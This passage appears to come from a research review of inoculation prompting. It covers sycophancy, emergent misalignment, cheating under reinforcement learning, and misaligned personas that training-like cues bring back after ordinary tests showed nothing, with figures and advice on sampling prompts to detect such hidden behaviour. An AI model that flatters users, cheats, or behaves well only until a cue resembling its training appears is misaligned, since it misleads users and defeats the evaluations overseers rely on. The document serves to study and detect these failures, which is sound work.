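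Their sycophancy experiment used SFT to train a small Gemma model on questions about greatest common divisors in which the user always proposed the right answer. The model learned to praise the user and confirm the solution, and it then confirmed wrong solutions too. Most training prompts that asserted the user was correct made the model confirm fewer wrong solutions. Most prompts that asked for praise did not, though they did make the model praise users less. Wording also mattered, as "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

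A model can accept fewer wrong solutions without telling the user what is wrong with them. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt this test to exclude shortcuts and found that inoculated models rarely gave genuine corrections.

Another possible explanation for the whole effect is that, if every training example carries the same unusual prompt, the model learns to show the trait only when it sees that prompt, whatever its content. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that fixed, arbitrary training prompts can keep a trait from appearing when those prompts are absent. This could explain why, in GPT-4.1, the Spanish instruction also reduced the capitalisation that Tan and colleagues wanted to keep.

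The control for this is a placebo prompt, which is similar in form but doesn't mention the trait. In Tan and colleagues' work on emergent misalignment from insecure code, a prompt describing subtle errors in the code prevented most of the misalignment, while a closely matched prompt about writing code did not. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a reduction from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3% with strong inoculation prompts, which was also a larger effect than placebos had. So the meaning of the instruction matters, but part of the benefit in some experiments probably comes from having any fixed prompt. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* gives no general figure for that part because it depended strongly on the setup. Varying the wording of the training prompt sometimes restored the wanted trait, but it often restored the unwanted one too.

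Both 2025 studies used only SFT. When Zhao and colleagues tried an inoculation prompt in their GRPO experiment, cheating still occurred in 23.3% to 45.1% of answers, depending on the test prompt, and the rate varied a great deal between runs.

### Behaviour that depends on cues from training

A trait that disappears from ordinary tests may still appear under other prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested for emergent misalignment after several treatments that seemed to prevent it. They asked open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, first in the usual form and then with a cue that resembled the training data. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

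| Model and training | Cue in the test prompt | Without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with benign chats | Answer as a Python string | under 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | Answer as a Python string | under 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 benign chats | Answer as a Python string | about 0.1 or less | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Question presented as class material | near 0 | 7.1 |

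The cues contained no instruction to behave badly. In the teaching case, models trained on secure code almost never behaved badly with the same cue, so the cue's effect depended on what the model had learned. A checkpoint comparison using only the usual questions would have shown almost no effect of training.

Inoculation can leave the same dependence on the prompt. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on answers consistent with Hitler's biography under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". All tests used the distinctive answer format from the training data. With no system prompt, four of ten inoculated models never called themselves Hitler and three did so at most 1% of the time, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. Restoring the training instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. "When roleplaying, be funny!" gave rates from 0% to 90%,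 depending on the seed, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in some models.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found a similar response to negated prompts, again with wide variation between seeds. A model can evidently respond more to the words or form of a training prompt than to its meaning, so a reader's judgement that a test prompt is harmless doesn't reliably predict how the model will respond to it.

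This dependence on the prompt isn't inevitable. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to tell obvious lies. The inoculation prompt later produced misalignment in 11.6% of answers when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself under that prompt, and in 21.6% when another model had written them. Including written reasoning in the training data reduced the problem further in a different model. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made only two of six models more likely to show the unwanted behaviour on request. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that some protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present at test time.

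### How many prompts a claim of absence needs

Suppose a model gives 800 answers under one system prompt and none shows the behaviour. If the answers are independent, the true rate under that prompt is below 0.37% with 95% confidence. This result is useful to a company that will deploy the model with exactly that prompt and similar questions. It provides almost no evidence about behaviour under other prompts, since the models in the table would have come close to passing the same test.

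A broader claim requires a sample of prompts. If a share $f$ of all plausible prompts triggers the behaviour, $k$ prompts drawn at random will all miss it with probability $(1-f)^k$. A 95% chance of including at least one triggering prompt requires 29 prompts if $f$ is 10%, 59 if it is 5%, and 299 if it is 1%. With a fixed number of answers, it is better to spread them across many prompts. Suppose 5% of prompts trigger the behaviour, each in half of its answers. Sampling 800 answers to one random prompt gives a 5% chance of finding the behaviour, while sampling ten answers to each of 80 random prompts gives a 98% chance.

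Detecting a behaviour also takes more answers when the prompt triggers it only rarely. If the behaviour occurs in 0.41% of answers under that prompt, an experimenter needs about 730 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) found 3 misaligned responses among 721 for an inoculated Qwen3-32B model under benign cues, and notes that using one training seed and eight questions limits the conclusion.

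Random sampling will still miss triggers that are rare in ordinary use, so a claim that training left no trace of a behaviour also needs prompts chosen for their resemblance to training:

- the exact system prompts and user instructions used in training
- several rewordings of each, and instructions with the opposite meaning
- harmless prompts that share a topic, a phrase or an output format with the training data
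- different kinds of task, especially ones in which the model uses tools

The last group matters because safety training can work on only one kind of task. Dubiński and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which such training removed misalignment on chat-like tests but left up to 70% of it on some tests of models acting as agents.

Researchers with access to the weights can choose among many candidate prompts by comparing activations. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts recovered more of a suppressed behaviour when the hidden states they produced were closer to those produced by the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted a prompt's strength better than similarity between the texts did. Researchers should also test every selected prompt on the starting checkpoint and on a copy trained on clean data. Otherwise,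 they could mistake a prompt that would bring out the behaviour in any model for evidence of what this one had learned.

Outsiders testing a closed model can sample ordinary prompts, but they usually don't know which ones resemble the prompts used in training. They can report that a behaviour was absent under the prompts they tried, and estimate how common a trigger could be among similar prompts. Ruling out a trigger tied to the training data would require the developer to disclose the training prompts or run the tests itself.
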